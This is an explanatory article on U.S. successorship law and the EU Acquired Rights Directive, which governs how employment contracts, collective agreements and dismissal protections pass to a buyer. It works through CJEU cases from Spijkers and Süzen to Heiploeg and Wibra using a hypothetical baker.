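Still, the Supreme Court in *Fall River* called industrial peace the Act's "overriding policy", while the D.C. Circuit treated stability as one of several purposes and one that could not outweigh the specific guarantees of free choice and majority rule. Judges who take the D.C. Circuit's view might have sided with Powell about the counting date if the Supreme Court had not already decided it.

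*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review the Board's findings about a particular workplace. But the Board must explain its conclusions, as the D.C. Circuit's *Stein, Inc. v. NLRB* (2025) illustrates. Stein had won a contract to process slag and scrap at a steel plant in Middletown, Ohio, where three unions had represented three groups of workers. It recognized only one of the unions, for the whole workforce. Nobody disputed that the business had continued or that most of the workers came from the previous contractor. The dispute was over a third condition, that the old bargaining units still be appropriate.

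The Board presumes that the units are appropriate, and it found that Stein had not changed the work enough to overcome that presumption. The court sent the case back because the three units might already have been inappropriate under the previous contractor, and the Board had dismissed that possibility in a single sentence. The court described its review as "deferential but not toothless". The ruling partly addresses Rehnquist's complaint in *Burns* that the Board had simply carried over the old unit.

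The successor bar remains Board policy for now, but the July ruling helps employers throughout the country because, as Proskauer points out, an employer can take any reviewable Board order to the D.C. Circuit. The Board may also drop the bar. The law firm McNees reports that in March 2026 two members said they had applied it only because there was no three-member majority to reconsider it. Republicans now hold a three-member majority. They could also try to move the counting date, because the Supreme Court held only that the Board's rule was reasonable, not that the Act required it.

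## The Acquired Rights Directive: employment contracts move automatically

Because national laws on the sale of a business differed so much, the European Commission, the executive of the European Community, proposed a common rule in 1974. The member states' governments adopted it in 1977. According to the *Commission Report on Council Directive 2001/23/EC* (2007), the rule was meant to give workers comparable protection in every country and to place comparable obligations on companies.

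The 1977 text did not define a transfer or mention bankruptcy. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed both in its judgments, and in 1998 the governments wrote versions of its answers into the Directive. They also let states require sellers to tell buyers which obligations the buyers would inherit, and guaranteed workers a way to bring claims in court. The 2001 version only consolidated the amended text. The European Union explained in the preamble that the new definition of a transfer had not changed the Directive's scope. The only later amendment, in 2015, extended the Directive to ships sold as part of a larger business.

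Most of the early disputes were about whether a transfer had happened. The Commission counted 44 judgments up to August 2006, of which 30 concerned the directive's scope, and most of those 30 addressed this question. The test for a transfer, retention of identity, has its own case law. Once a court finds a transfer, much of what follows is automatic.

### One contract before and after a sale

Eva, an imaginary baker, has worked for the same bakery company for 12 years. She earns €2,600 a month, and the company still owes her half of her June pay, €1,300. On 1 July 2026 the company sells the bakery to a larger chain, with its ovens, customers and staff. The sale is clearly a transfer under the Directive.

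Under Article 3(1), the seller's rights and obligations under every employment contract that exists on the transfer date pass to the buyer "by reason of such transfer". From 1 July the chain is Eva's employer and owes her €2,600 a month. She does not have to sign anything. The two companies cannot exclude her by listing only the staff the chain wants in the sale contract, because the move does not depend on what either company intends, as the Commission's report confirms.

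The chain also owes her the €1,300, because under Article 3(2) an obligation passes to the buyer whether or not the seller disclosed it. The buyer in *Golden State*, by contrast, was liable because it had known about the dismissed driver. If the seller never mentioned the debt, the chain can claim against the seller, provided the sale contract includes a warranty.

Eva has a weaker claim against the seller. In principle the transfer releases the old employer from its obligations, whether or not the workers agree. She would be worse off if a solvent seller transferred the debt for her unpaid wages to a buyer that couldn't pay it. The Directive lets member states protect against this by making both companies liable for debts that arose before the transfer, and 14 of the 25 had done so by 2007. Elsewhere a worker's protection depends largely on the buyer's finances.

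Eva's 12 years of service matter mainly because other rights are calculated from them. In *Collino* (2000), a case about Italian telecommunications workers, the CJEU held that the buyer must count years with the old employer when calculating financial rights that depend on them, such as a termination payment, although length of service is not itself a right that transfers. If national law gave Eva a week's severance pay for each year of service and the chain made her redundant in 2029, she would receive 15 weeks' pay instead of three.

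Company pensions are the main exception. Unless a state decides otherwise, the new employer does not have to continue a supplementary scheme for old age, invalidity or survivors' benefits. States must still protect the benefits workers have already built up. In 2007 the Commission found that 13 states transferred these pension rights along with workers' other rights. In the rest, a worker could lose a valuable part of her future pay even if she kept her wages.

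### The collective agreement

Part of Eva's pay comes from a collective agreement that runs until the end of 2027 and provides for a 4 percent raise on 1 January 2027. Article 3(3) binds the chain to the agreed terms, as it would have bound the seller, until the agreement ends or another one applies. So in January 2027 her pay rises by €104 to €2,704, although the chain never negotiated with her union.

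States may set a shorter period of at least one year, and ten had set some limit by 2007. In a state that chose the minimum, the chain's duty under this article would end on 1 July 2027, six months before the agreement expires. Eva's raise falls within the first year, so she would get it in any state unless a different collective agreement replaced the old one first.

A replacement agreement can also lower her pay. If the chain already has an agreement covering its bakers, the Directive allows that agreement to replace the old one. The CJEU limited this in *Scattolon* (2011), which concerned a cleaner in Italian schools whose employer had changed from a local authority to the state. The court held that moving to the new employer's agreement must not leave transferred workers with a substantial loss of pay compared with their position immediately before the transfer.

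### Dismissals and changes to the job

Article 4 forbids both companies to dismiss Eva because of the transfer itself, but it allows dismissals for "economic, technical or organisational reasons entailing changes in the workforce". If the chain dismissed her to give her job to one of its own bakers, it would probably breach Article 4, since it would need as many bakers as before. If it closed the night shift because demand had fallen, it could make people redundant under ordinary national law.

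Often the reason for a dismissal is less clear. Suppose the chain stops baking on the site and supplies the shop from a central plant it already owns. It could do this only because it bought the bakery, but the reason for dismissing bakers is also organisational, because the chain needs fewer of them. Article 4 therefore protects Eva better against being replaced than against being made redundant.

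A seller might dismiss staff shortly before the sale to make the business more attractive. According to the Commission's report, workers whom the seller dismissed unlawfully, and whom the buyer did not take back, can bring their claim against the buyer. Otherwise the seller could prevent any contracts from transferring by dismissing everyone the day before. States may exclude some groups of workers from Article 4 if national law gives them no protection against dismissal, but only four did so in 2007.

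Under Article 4(2), the employer is also considered responsible if a contract ends because the transfer made working conditions substantially worse for the worker, even if the worker resigns. National law determines what compensation follows.

### What happens to the workers' representatives

Suppose Eva's colleagues had elected a staff representative. Under Article 6, the representative keeps the same status and functions if the bakery "preserves its autonomy". The Commission takes this to mean that the business remains a distinct operational unit and is not absorbed into a more complex structure. If the chain runs the bakery as a separate site, the representative stays in office as long as the legal conditions for having one still exist. If the chain merges the bakers into a larger department, the state must ensure that they remain properly represented until the workers can choose or appoint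 a new representative.

Both companies must inform the workers' representatives of the date, reasons and consequences of the transfer before it is complete, and must consult them about any planned measures that affect the workers. If a workplace has no representatives through no fault of the workers, the companies must inform the workers directly in advance. France wanted every employee to receive individual notice of the rights that apply after a transfer. The Commission rejected this as an excessive burden on employers, although a worker who doesn't know that her contract has moved is unlikely to enforce it.

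### Workers may refuse to move but may not sell their protection

In February 1983 the lease of a Danish restaurant passed to a company called Daddy's Dance Hall, which took on the restaurant's manager under a new contract. The contract gave him a fixed salary instead of commission and set a three-month trial period, during which either side could end it on 14 days' notice. The company dismissed him on those terms in April. The Danish courts had to decide whether he could legally have agreed to give up the rights he had from his previous employment.

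The CJEU held in *Daddy's Dance Hall* (1988) that a worker cannot waive the rights the Directive gives him, even if he receives something in return that leaves him no worse off overall. The new employer may change the contract to the same extent that national law would have allowed the old employer to, but the transfer itself must not be the reason.

This makes it harder for a buyer to put everyone on the same terms. If the chain offered Eva an extra €200 a month to accept the shorter notice period that its other bakers have, the agreement could be invalid because its purpose was to deal with the effects of the sale. The United Kingdom asked for such agreements to be allowed when they did not harm workers overall. The Commission refused in its 2007 report and suggested collective agreements instead, because workers would have representatives to protect them. The rule will sometimes stop a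 worker from accepting a good offer. Without the rule, though, she would be negotiating alone with a new employer on whom her job depends, and a court would find it hard to compare the value of a raise with that of a longer notice period.

A worker may, however, decline to move. In *Katsikas* (1992), a restaurant worker in Germany refused to work for the person who had taken over the restaurant, and his old employer dismissed him. The CJEU held that the Directive did not oblige him to move, because workers must be free to choose their employer.

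The Directive does not guarantee that a worker who refuses to transfer can stay with her old employer. Member states may treat her refusal as a resignation, treat the contract as ended by the employer, or keep it in force with the old employer, as Germany does. Eva is therefore freer to leave the chain than to renegotiate with it.

### Later collective agreements

Eva's January raise was already in the agreement when the bakery changed hands. It is harder to say whether she is also entitled to raises that employers and unions agree on later, without the chain's involvement. The question arises when a contract ties pay to an industry agreement "as amended from time to time". Such a clause is called dynamic because it follows each new agreement. On a static reading, the buyer must follow only the agreement in force on the date of the transfer.

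In *Werhof* (2006), a German metalworker's contract referred to the collective agreements of the metal industry. His part of the business passed to a company that did not belong to the employers' association, and he claimed a raise that the association and the union had agreed after the transfer. The CJEU held that the Directive did not require the new employer to pay it. A dynamic reading of the contract, which would include later agreements, could have bound the company to the decisions of an association it had a right not to join.

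That still seemed to leave states free to do more for workers, because Article 8 allows national rules that are "more favourable to employees". British law appeared to do so in *Alemo-Herron* (2013). The London borough of Lewisham contracted out its leisure services in 2002, and the business passed to a private company, Parkwood, in 2004. The workers' contracts tied their pay to the rates negotiated "from time to time" by a national council of local government employers and unions. Parkwood could not join the council, and it refused to pay the raises the council agreed after the transfer.

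The United Kingdom Supreme Court thought the workers would have won under ordinary English contract law, but asked the CJEU whether the Directive allowed that result. The CJEU ruled that the Directive did not let a state enforce a dynamic clause against a buyer that had no chance to take part in the negotiations. It reasoned that the Directive had to balance the interests of workers and buyers, and that a private company taking over a public service might need to make considerable changes. Binding Parkwood to the clause would damage the essence of its freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

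Many labor lawyers criticized the judgment. Stephen Weatherill, a professor of EU law at Oxford, wrote in 2014 of an "improper veneration" of freedom of contract. One objection is that the CJEU turned a minimum standard into a limit on how far states may protect workers, despite Article 8. Another is that freedom of contract could just as well have favored the workers, because Lewisham had freely agreed to the clause and Parkwood had freely bought a business whose contracts contained it. Parkwood could have offered a lower price to cover the risk of future raises.

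Those objections are strong, but Parkwood had a real problem. A council on which it had no representative could keep setting its wage bill for years, based on public budgets unrelated to its income. A price fixed in 2004 could allow for some of this risk, but hardly for an obligation with no end date. A rule that let Parkwood end the link to the council's pay decisions after a reasonable time would have addressed the problem without freezing the workers' pay from the start.

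In *Asklepios* (2017) the CJEU moved some way in that direction. Two German hospital workers had contracts that followed the collective agreements for local government employees, and the hospital was later privatized. The CJEU held that such a clause continues to bind the buyer dynamically if national law lets the buyer adjust the contract both with and without the worker's agreement. Germany's Federal Labour Court later found that German law meets this condition. German employers may dismiss a worker while offering her a new contract on different terms, but they need strong grounds to lower pay this way.

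Whether Eva gets the later raises depends on the country and on the wording of her contract. Under German law, a dynamic clause could entitle her to every later raise unless the chain could justify changing her contract. If national law gave the chain no way to change the contract unilaterally and no part in the negotiations, *Alemo-Herron* would prevent her from claiming any raise agreed after 1 July 2026. A system that protects existing contracts more firmly may therefore give workers less when a new agreement is reached.

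### One worker, two new employers

When an employee's work is divided between two new employers, it is unclear where her contract should automatically transfer. This happened in *ISS Facility Services* (2020). The Belgian city of Ghent had divided the cleaning of its buildings into three lots: museums and historic buildings, libraries and community centers, and administrative buildings. ISS cleaned all three, and Sonia Govaerts managed the work. In 2013 the city invited new bids, and ISS lost the first and third lots to Atalian and the second to another company. ISS told Govaerts that she now worked for Atalian, which denied it.

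The CJEU considered transferring the whole contract to Atalian, which had taken over her main tasks. This would have protected her but could have required Atalian to employ a full-time manager when it had taken over only part of her work. Leaving her with ISS would have defeated the Directive's purpose. The court decided that a contract can be divided among the new employers in proportion to the tasks the worker performs for each part of the business. If four-fifths of a manager's work concerned the lots that went to Atalian, she would work four days a week for Atalian and one for the other company.

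The division must be possible, and it must not worsen her working conditions or weaken the rights that the Directive protects. The national court decides whether it meets these requirements. If the division fails them and the employment ends, the new employers count as responsible for ending it under Article 4, even if the worker resigns.

In practice, a manager with two employers has to arrange holidays with both, both may want her on the same morning, and the one-day job may not last. A court that took the conditions seriously would probably find that many full-time jobs cannot be split without harm. Under the judgment, those workers would then lose their jobs and receive compensation.

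### When the old employer is insolvent

Requiring a buyer to take the whole staff can hurt workers if the seller is bankrupt, because the buyer may purchase only the machines and leave everyone out of work. Partly for this reason, the CJEU held in *Abels* (1985) that the 1977 Directive did not cover sales out of bankruptcy. Article 5(1) now excludes Articles 3 and 4 if the seller is in bankruptcy or similar proceedings that aim to liquidate its assets and are supervised by a public authority.

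If Eva's employer had gone bankrupt in this way, the chain could have bought the bakery and chosen whether to hire her and at what wage. She would have had to claim her €1,300 from the bankrupt company or from the national fund that guarantees unpaid wages. But states may keep Articles 3 and 4 in force during bankruptcy, and the Commission counted 11 states that did.

States may also choose a middle course under Article 5(2). They can let the contracts move without the old wage debts, provided a guarantee fund protects the workers. They can also let the workers' representatives agree to less favorable terms to save the business. Six states used these options in 2007. None had figures on how many businesses the options had saved, so the economic argument for weaker protection was plausible but had little evidence behind it.

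The hardest cases involve a "pre-pack", in which a company in trouble arranges a sale before it declares bankruptcy and completes it almost immediately afterwards. Estro, a large Dutch childcare company, arranged one in 2014. Smallsteps, a company connected with Estro's owners, bought most of the centers and took on most of the staff. According to Agence Europe's *System for protecting workers can be maintained during conclusion of a pre-pack*, about 1,000 people lost their jobs. Four of them and their union sued, claiming that the four now worked for Smallsteps on their old terms.

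In *Smallsteps* (2017), the CJEU sided with the workers, subject to the Dutch court's view of the facts. The CJEU's *Employees’ rights in the event of transfers of undertakings* explains that the sale could count as part of bankruptcy proceedings because it took effect after the declaration of insolvency. But its purpose was to keep the viable centers running rather than to liquidate Estro. A public authority also had no real control over the preparations, since the administrator and judge whom the court had chosen in advance had no formal powers yet. Article 5(1) therefore did not apply.

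The ruling did not entitle all of Estro's staff to back pay. The labor law professor Evert Verhulp, quoted by DutchNews.nl (2017), thought that they had all legally become employees of Smallsteps. But to claim back pay, they would have had to make clear that they wanted to go on working, as the four had done. Someone who had accepted her dismissal and looked for another job could have lost her claim without learning that she had a new employer.

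Five years later the CJEU accepted a Dutch pre-pack in principle. Heiploeg, a shrimp wholesaler, had suffered losses and then received a large cartel fine, and no bank would lend it the money to pay. Its successor kept about two-thirds of the staff on worse terms. This time bankruptcy was inevitable, and the CJEU (2022) distinguished the earlier pre-pack because that one had not been aimed at liquidation. The court was also more willing to find sufficient public supervision. Loyens & Loeff's *Transfer of undertakings and pre-pack* lists the reasons: the court could replace the prospective administrator or stop the procedure, the administrator could be liable for misconduct, and the supervising judge could refuse the sale once bankruptcy began.

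But the exception applied only if statutes or regulations governed the pre-pack, and the Dutch procedure had developed through court practice. The CJEU considered court practice too uncertain a basis for taking away workers' rights. The requirement is sensible because the two cases are otherwise hard to tell apart. A seller that wants the best price for its creditors and a seller that wants to save the business will usually both sell it as a going concern. Judges have to infer the main purpose from whether the company could have survived and whom the sale was meant to benefit.

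### Wibra and the sale a court had refused

Belgium had a separate procedure for rescuing a struggling business by transferring it under court supervision, and its law let the buyer choose which workers to keep. Mondaq's *Judgment of Court of Justice of the European Union* reports that the CJEU rejected that choice in *Plessers*. The procedure was meant to maintain the business, so the bankruptcy exception did not apply and the workers' contracts had to move to the buyer.

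In 2020, after years of losses and the first months of the pandemic, the Belgian shop chain Wibra applied for judicial restructuring and planned to cut its 81 shops to 36. According to RetailDetail, a court in Ghent refused to approve the plan. Wibra declared bankruptcy, and the next day its managers reopened the 36 shops that the plan would have kept. The bankruptcy had ended every employment contract, but 183 people whom the managers wanted to keep received new ones.

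The labor tribunal in Liège ordered compensation of €3,500 for each worker concerned, because the company that dismissed them had not followed Belgian rules on collective dismissals. But that company was bankrupt. Before deciding whether the new company could be liable, the tribunal asked the CJEU in July 2023 whether the exception in Article 5(1) covered such a sale.

On 3 April 2025 the CJEU ruled that the Directive's bankruptcy exception could apply to a sale even though the sale carried out an agreement that the parties had made before the bankruptcy and a court had declined to approve. The Hugo Sinzheimer Institut's *HSI Report 2/2025* (2025) summarizes three conditions for the exception. The bankruptcy must actually have aimed to liquidate the seller's assets, a public authority must have supervised it, and no one must have abused it.

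The judgment is consistent with the wording of Article 5(1), since a bankruptcy that follows a failed rescue is still a bankruptcy. But it lets a buyer choose which staff to keep after a bankruptcy, which *Plessers* forbids in a rescue. Much now depends on what counts as misuse of insolvency proceedings, which Article 5(4) requires states to prevent but does not define, so national judges will have to decide case by case. The speed of Wibra's restart and the managers' role on both sides are reasons for suspicion, but a quick sale can also preserve a shop's value, and the managers may have been the only buyers.

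### Pre-packs in every member state

The distinction will matter more often once every member state has pre-packs. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/799* (2026) requires national insolvency laws to provide for them, and Freshfields' *EU Insolvency Law* (2026) gives 22 January 2029 as the deadline for most of the directive's provisions. The new procedures will rest on statute, so they should meet the condition that the Dutch pre-pack failed to meet in *Heiploeg*.

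The new law leaves the Acquired Rights Directive unchanged. The new law's preamble applies the bankruptcy exception to pre-packs whose main purpose is to pay creditors as much as possible while preserving as many jobs as possible. A seller can easily claim that purpose, and a preamble can guide the CJEU but cannot override the Directive's text. *Employees’ protection under the EU Pre-pack Directive after the Trilogue* (2025), a University of Amsterdam article, argues that workers will still transfer when the buyer is closely related to the seller. That fits *Smallsteps*, where the owners' connection with the buyer made the bankruptcy look more like a reorganization.

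States may also add protection by requiring a related buyer that makes the best bid to maintain the employment contracts. The Netherlands has been considering a broader rule for buyers of bankrupt businesses in general. According to Loyens & Loeff, the bill would require the buyer to offer jobs to all the employees unless economic circumstances made redundancies unavoidable. Under such a rule, Eva would probably get an offer from the chain even if her old employer had gone bankrupt, but she would have to accept it to get the job, whereas in an ordinary sale her contract moves without an offer.

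## Spijkers and Süzen: how EU law decides that a business has kept its identity

Under the Directive, employment contracts move to a new employer only if the business keeps its identity. Eva's bakery clearly meets this test, because the chain bought it as a running business. The leading case was harder because the business had shut down before anyone bought it.

Spijkers was assistant manager of a slaughterhouse at Ubach over Worms, in the Netherlands, owned by a company called Colaris. On 27 December 1982 Colaris sold the building, the land and certain goods to another company, Benedik. By then Colaris had stopped operating, and the business had no goodwill left, meaning its name and customer relationships were worth nothing. Benedik began running a slaughterhouse there on 7 February 1983, and a court declared Colaris insolvent in March. Benedik took on all the staff except Spijkers and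 a colleague who was too ill to work. Spijkers claimed his wages from the date of the sale, and either work or compensation.

Two Dutch courts rejected his claim, and the Dutch Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice what counts as a transfer. Before the judges ruled, Gordon Slynn advised them as Advocate General, a member of the court who does not vote. In the Court of Justice's *Opinion of Advocate General* (1986), he recommended a "realistic and robust" view of all the facts, with more attention to substance than to form. He thought the essential question was whether the buyer had obtained a business that it could continue to operate. Neither a gap in trading nor the loss of goodwill was conclusive, because a buyer might close the premises for a while to renovate them or might want different customers from the seller's. Slynn accepted that a company may sell bare assets without selling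 a business, but he warned that a sale could also be disguised this way to avoid obligations to workers.

### Seven factors without fixed weights

In *Spijkers v Gebroeders Benedik Abattoir*, decided in March 1986, the European Court of Justice held that the decisive criterion is whether the business retains its identity. The buyer must have acquired a going concern, not just assets. One sign of this is that the buyer continues or resumes the same or similar activities. National courts must consider all the facts, including seven that the Court of Justice listed.

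| Factor | At the slaughterhouse |
|---|---|
| Type of business | A slaughterhouse before and after the sale |
| Tangible assets, such as buildings and equipment | Benedik bought the building, the land and certain goods |
| Value of intangible assets, such as goodwill | Nothing left |
| Whether most of the staff move | All but two did |
| Whether the customers move | Apparently not, though the parties disputed this |
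| Similarity of the activities | The same kind of work, though the parties disputed this too |
| Length of any interruption | At least six weeks |

Judges must consider the seven factors together, and none decides a case alone. The Court of Justice assigned them no weights and left the Dutch courts to decide whether the slaughterhouse had kept its identity. Slynn's reasoning gave Spijkers a good case, because Benedik had bought the building and taken on nearly all of the people who knew how to run it. If Spijkers was right, Benedik became his employer on the day of the sale, even though it had chosen not to hire him.

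National courts still use the list. According to Cyprus Mail, the Supreme Court of Cyprus considered most of these factors in a March 2025 ruling about eight employees who lost their jobs when a company took over a school. The school had the same licenses and was aimed at the same families, so the court held the new company liable for the dismissals.

An unweighted list of factors lets judges deal sensibly with unusual facts, but it does not help an employer or a worker predict the result. *Recent Developments in the Law Relating to Transfers of Undertakings* (Garde, 2002) describes how national courts, lacking a clear definition, sent the Court of Justice more and more cases with detailed questions about particular facts. Many of these cases concerned services that one firm performs for another, where there may be no building or machine to sell.

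### One cleaner at a savings bank

Christel Schmidt cleaned a savings bank's branch in Wacken, in northern Germany. In February 1992 the bank dismissed her because it was refurbishing the branch and wanted it cleaned by Spiegelblank, the firm that already cleaned most of its other premises. Spiegelblank offered her a job at a higher monthly wage. She refused because she would have had a larger area to clean and calculated that her hourly pay would fall.

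In *Schmidt v Spar- und Leihkasse der früheren Ämter Bordesholm, Kiel und Cronshagen* (1994), the German and British governments argued that the bank had transferred neither an economic unit nor any assets. The Court of Justice disagreed. The Directive protects all employees, so one person's work could be "part of a business". It did not matter that cleaning was only a sideline for a bank, or that no equipment had changed hands. The same cleaning would continue, and Spiegelblank had offered to take Schmidt on, which the court considered typical of a transfer.

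The judgment came close to making similar work sufficient on its own, although the court had held in *Spijkers* that no single factor was. Garde reports strong criticism of the judgment in Germany and France, where many thought it put too heavy a burden on employers. France's highest civil court refused to follow it in 1995.

In March 1996 the court found a transfer in a case about a Ford dealership in Brussels, although again no tangible assets had moved. The dealer, Anfo Motors, was closing down, and Ford, its main shareholder, gave the dealership to an independent company, Novarobel, which took on 14 of Anfo's 64 employees. Two salesmen refused to move to Novarobel and claimed compensation, arguing that Anfo had simply closed.

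In *Albert Merckx and Patrick Neuhuys v Ford Motors Company Belgium SA* (1996), the Court of Justice noted that Novarobel sold the same make of car in the same territory without a break, and that Anfo had written to its customers recommending the new dealer. The salesmen argued that there could be no transfer because Anfo had dismissed most of its staff. The court answered that the dismissals might have been lawful for economic reasons, and that if they were unlawful, that could not affect whether a transfer had taken place. This answer is difficult to reconcile with the court's decision in *Süzen* a year later.

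### Losing a cleaning contract is not a transfer

Ayse Süzen cleaned a secondary school in Bonn. Her employer lost the contract to another firm and dismissed her. Eight cleaners did the work and the new firm took on none of them, according to *Suzen v Zehnacker Gebaudereinigung GmbH Krankenhausservice*, a commentary by Thompsons, a British law firm that represents trade unions. Nicholas Underhill, a London barrister, wrote at the time in *Nicholas Underhill ponders the effect of the latest Tupe ruling* that every such change of contractor had conventionally been treated as a transfer.

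On 11 March 1997 the Court of Justice rejected that view. Eurofound's *European Court of Justice U-turn on transfers brings uncertainty for employees* (1997) called the ruling a potential "U-turn". The court reasoned that an entity is more than the activity it carries on. Its identity also depends on its workforce, managers, organization of work, methods and, where relevant, equipment. A cleaning firm that loses one customer still has all of these, so losing a contract to a competitor does not by itself show that any part of the firm has moved.

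A cleaning business has hardly any assets, so the court then had to explain how one could be transferred. It reasoned that in some labor-intensive sectors, a group of workers who permanently do a job together may be the economic entity. That entity keeps its identity if the new employer continues the work and takes on "a major part, in terms of their numbers and skills", of the staff the old employer assigned to that work. The Directive therefore does not apply to a change of cleaning contractor if the new firm takes over neither significant assets nor a major part of the staff.

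The phrase "numbers and skills" is open to interpretation. Thompsons suggested that a few managers or specialists could be a major part of the staff if the contract depended on their expertise. That reading is plausible for a laboratory, but it would rarely help school cleaners. Their skills are similar and common, so the number who move is likely to matter most.

The court did not say it was overruling *Schmidt*. Thompsons thought the older judgment remained valid, while Garde thought the court had implicitly overruled it, because in two 1998 judgments about cleaning, home help and security guards it relied on *Süzen* and did not mention *Schmidt*. The two results can be reconciled on their facts, because Schmidt was the entire workforce, Spiegelblank had offered her a job, and the court had counted that offer as evidence. But the reasoning in *Schmidt* still conflicts with *Süzen*, because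 it treated the continued cleaning as the main reason for finding a transfer.

The court's 1998 judgments also clarified the order of the inquiry. A national judge must first decide whether the old employer had a stable economic entity. Sending some workers and materials to finish a single building project, for example, is not normally enough. The judge then considers whether that entity has moved. In the same year, the member states' governments added to the Directive a definition that closely resembles the court's wording in *Süzen*. Garde thinks they probably wanted to limit the court's discretion. This did not settle much, since several national courts declined the court's invitation to withdraw questions they had already sent.

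### Buses without drivers' old terms, and a kitchen without its cooks

After *Süzen*, the weight of each factor depends on the activity. In labor-intensive work such as cleaning or guarding, the main factor is whether the staff move to the new employer. In asset-intensive work, it is whether the equipment does. A group of Finnish bus drivers fell outside the directive's protection because their new employer did not take over the old employer's buses.

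The public transport board for greater Helsinki put seven local bus routes out to tender and awarded them for three years to a new operator, Liikenne. The old operator, which had run the routes with 26 buses, dismissed 45 drivers. Liikenne hired all 33 who applied, along with 18 others. It paid them under the national collective agreement for the industry, which was less favorable overall than their old terms. It had ordered 22 new buses and leased two from the old operator for a few months while it waited for them. It also bought some of the drivers' old uniforms. Two drivers claimed that Liikenne owed them their previous terms.

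In *Oy Liikenne Ab v Liskojärvi and Juntunen* (2001), the Court of Justice held that a bus operation does not keep its identity if the new operator does not take over significant tangible assets, because bus transport requires substantial equipment and therefore does not rest essentially on manpower. Liikenne had hired 73 percent of the previous operator's drivers, and they would probably have won if they had been cleaners. The drivers' representative argued that the right to run the routes was itself a valuable asset. The court replied that its value in principle falls to nothing when the old contract expires, because anyone can then bid for the next one.

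Liikenne had also argued that applying the Directive to public tenders would burden the winner with obligations it knew nothing about. The court did not accept this. A bidder has to estimate whether it will need the old operator's staff and equipment, and whether taking them will amount to a transfer. Such uncertainty is a normal part of competition, in the court's view. That is reasonable for fuel prices or passenger numbers, but less so for a legal test whose result a bidder may learn only from a judge several years later. (The Finnish drivers first won in June 1996, and the Court of Justice ruled against their interpretation in January 2001.)

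Garde objected that the court had ranked the two main factors, staff and assets, when it could have told the Finnish judges to weigh both. The court now considered staff decisive only if a business could function without significant assets. The assets requirement can also be arbitrary from a worker's point of view. Garde cites the labor lawyer Paul Davies's example of workers who empty the same dustbins as before. The Directive is likely to apply if the new contractor takes over the old contractor's refuse trucks, but if it uses trucks it already owned, that counts against a transfer.

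The ranking can also help workers, as it did at an Austrian orthopedic hospital. From November 1990 the company Sanrest cooked there for patients and staff, using the hospital's premises and equipment. Some years later the hospital gave the contract to Sodexho on the same basis (Thompsons' *Second generation TUPE*). Sodexho did not want Sanrest's employees. The Court of Justice held in *Carlito Abler and Others v Sodexho MM Catering Gesellschaft mbH* (2003) that the Directive applied anyway, because Sodexho used substantial parts of the equipment that Sanrest had used.

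The hospital already owned the kitchen, so Sodexho acquired nothing from Sanrest. The court had accepted in a 1999 case about British coal mines that ownership need not change. Digging mine tunnels takes a lot of machinery, but mine owners commonly supply it to whichever contractor does the work, according to the extracts in legalguide.ie's *Transfer*, so it meant little that one contractor had not handed any machines to the next.

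These rules can treat people in the same building very differently. Suppose a hospital replaces both its caterer and its cleaning firm, and neither new firm wants the existing staff. The kitchen workers' contracts move to the new caterer because it takes over the same ovens. The cleaners, who may have worked there just as long, have no claim against the new cleaning firm under *Süzen*. The results differ because the rules identify a business by what it mainly consists of, and that has little to do with which workers need protection.

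### Buses that were too old to take over

*Oy Liikenne* seemed to mean that a bus company could not keep its identity without its buses. In 2020 the Court of Justice limited that ruling. SBN had run the buses in a rural district of Brandenburg, in eastern Germany, since 2008. When the district sought bids for a new ten-year contract, SBN decided it could not make a profitable offer, closed down and dismissed its staff. The winner set up a subsidiary, OSL, which hired most of SBN's drivers and managers but took none of its buses, depots or workshops.

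One driver, Reiner Grafe, had worked for SBN and its predecessor since 1978. OSL hired him but put him at the entry level of its pay scale. Another, Jürgen Pohle, had worked there since 1979, and OSL did not hire him. He claimed either that his dismissal was unlawful or that SBN owed him €68,034.56 in compensation. SBN argued that there had been a transfer, so Pohle's contract had passed to OSL and SBN owed him nothing. OSL relied on *Oy Liikenne* to argue that there had been no transfer.

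SBN's buses were on average 13 years old, and the district allowed none older than 15. They met the Euro 3 or Euro 4 emission standards, whereas the new contract required Euro 6, and they were not accessible to disabled passengers. If SBN had kept the routes, it would soon have had to replace the buses itself. In *Grafe and Pohle* (2020), the Court of Justice held that leaving assets behind does not necessarily rule out a transfer if legal, environmental or technical constraints are the reason. The court noted that nothing in *Oy Liikenne* suggested such constraints had applied in Helsinki.

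The German court still had to consider the other factors, but the Court of Justice suggested that there had been a transfer. The service had continued without a break, probably on many of the same routes and for many of the same passengers. Experienced drivers were scarce in the district, and they had to know the routes, fares and train connections well enough to advise passengers. The business could therefore keep its identity through its drivers, even though it also needed buses.

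The result is sensible, since obsolete buses were never going to be part of a continuing business. But it makes *Oy Liikenne* look harsher. Liikenne's decision to order new vehicles did not make bus driving in Helsinki any less dependent on its drivers, and they had no influence over that decision. A new operator with a free choice can still make a transfer less likely by bringing its own fleet.

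The cases now fit together only if one knows what each business mainly needed.

| Case | Activity | Equipment the new employer used | Old staff it took on | Transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Merckx* (1996) | Selling cars | None of the old dealer's | 14 of 64 | Yes |
| *Süzen* (1997) | Cleaning a school | None of significance | None of 8 | No |
| *Oy Liikenne* (2001) | City buses | Two leased buses, for a few months | 33 of 45 | No |
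| *Abler* (2003) | Hospital catering | The hospital's kitchen | It did not want them | Yes |
| *Grafe and Pohle* (2020) | Rural buses | None of the old buses | Most drivers and managers | Likely, but for the German court to decide |

*Merckx* is the outlier. The new dealer took neither tangible assets nor most of the staff. The best explanation is that a car dealership consists mainly of the exclusive right to sell one make in one area, and that right passed to the new dealer. The right to run the Helsinki bus routes did not help the drivers in the same way, because the board opened it to competition every few years.

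### When the buyer absorbs the business

A buyer may also take over a business's staff and equipment but absorb them into its own organization. In *Klarenberg* (2009), a German company that made measuring equipment for the steel industry sold some of its product lines to Ferrotron, which acquired the technology and hired several people from the department that Dietmar Klarenberg headed, but not Klarenberg. Ferrotron placed them in its own structure and also gave them work on other products. It argued that the old department no longer existed as a separate unit and so could not have kept its identity.

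The Court of Justice held that part of a business can keep its identity without keeping its organizational independence, as long as the "functional link" between what was transferred, such as staff, technology and equipment, survives. The new employer must still be able to use them together for the same or a similar activity. The court left the German judges to decide whether Ferrotron could do so.

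One reason was that if a transfer required the unit to stay separate, a buyer could escape the Directive by merging it into its own departments on the first day. Another was that Article 6 has separate rules on workers' representatives for a business that loses its autonomy, and those rules would be pointless if losing autonomy meant that no transfer had taken place.

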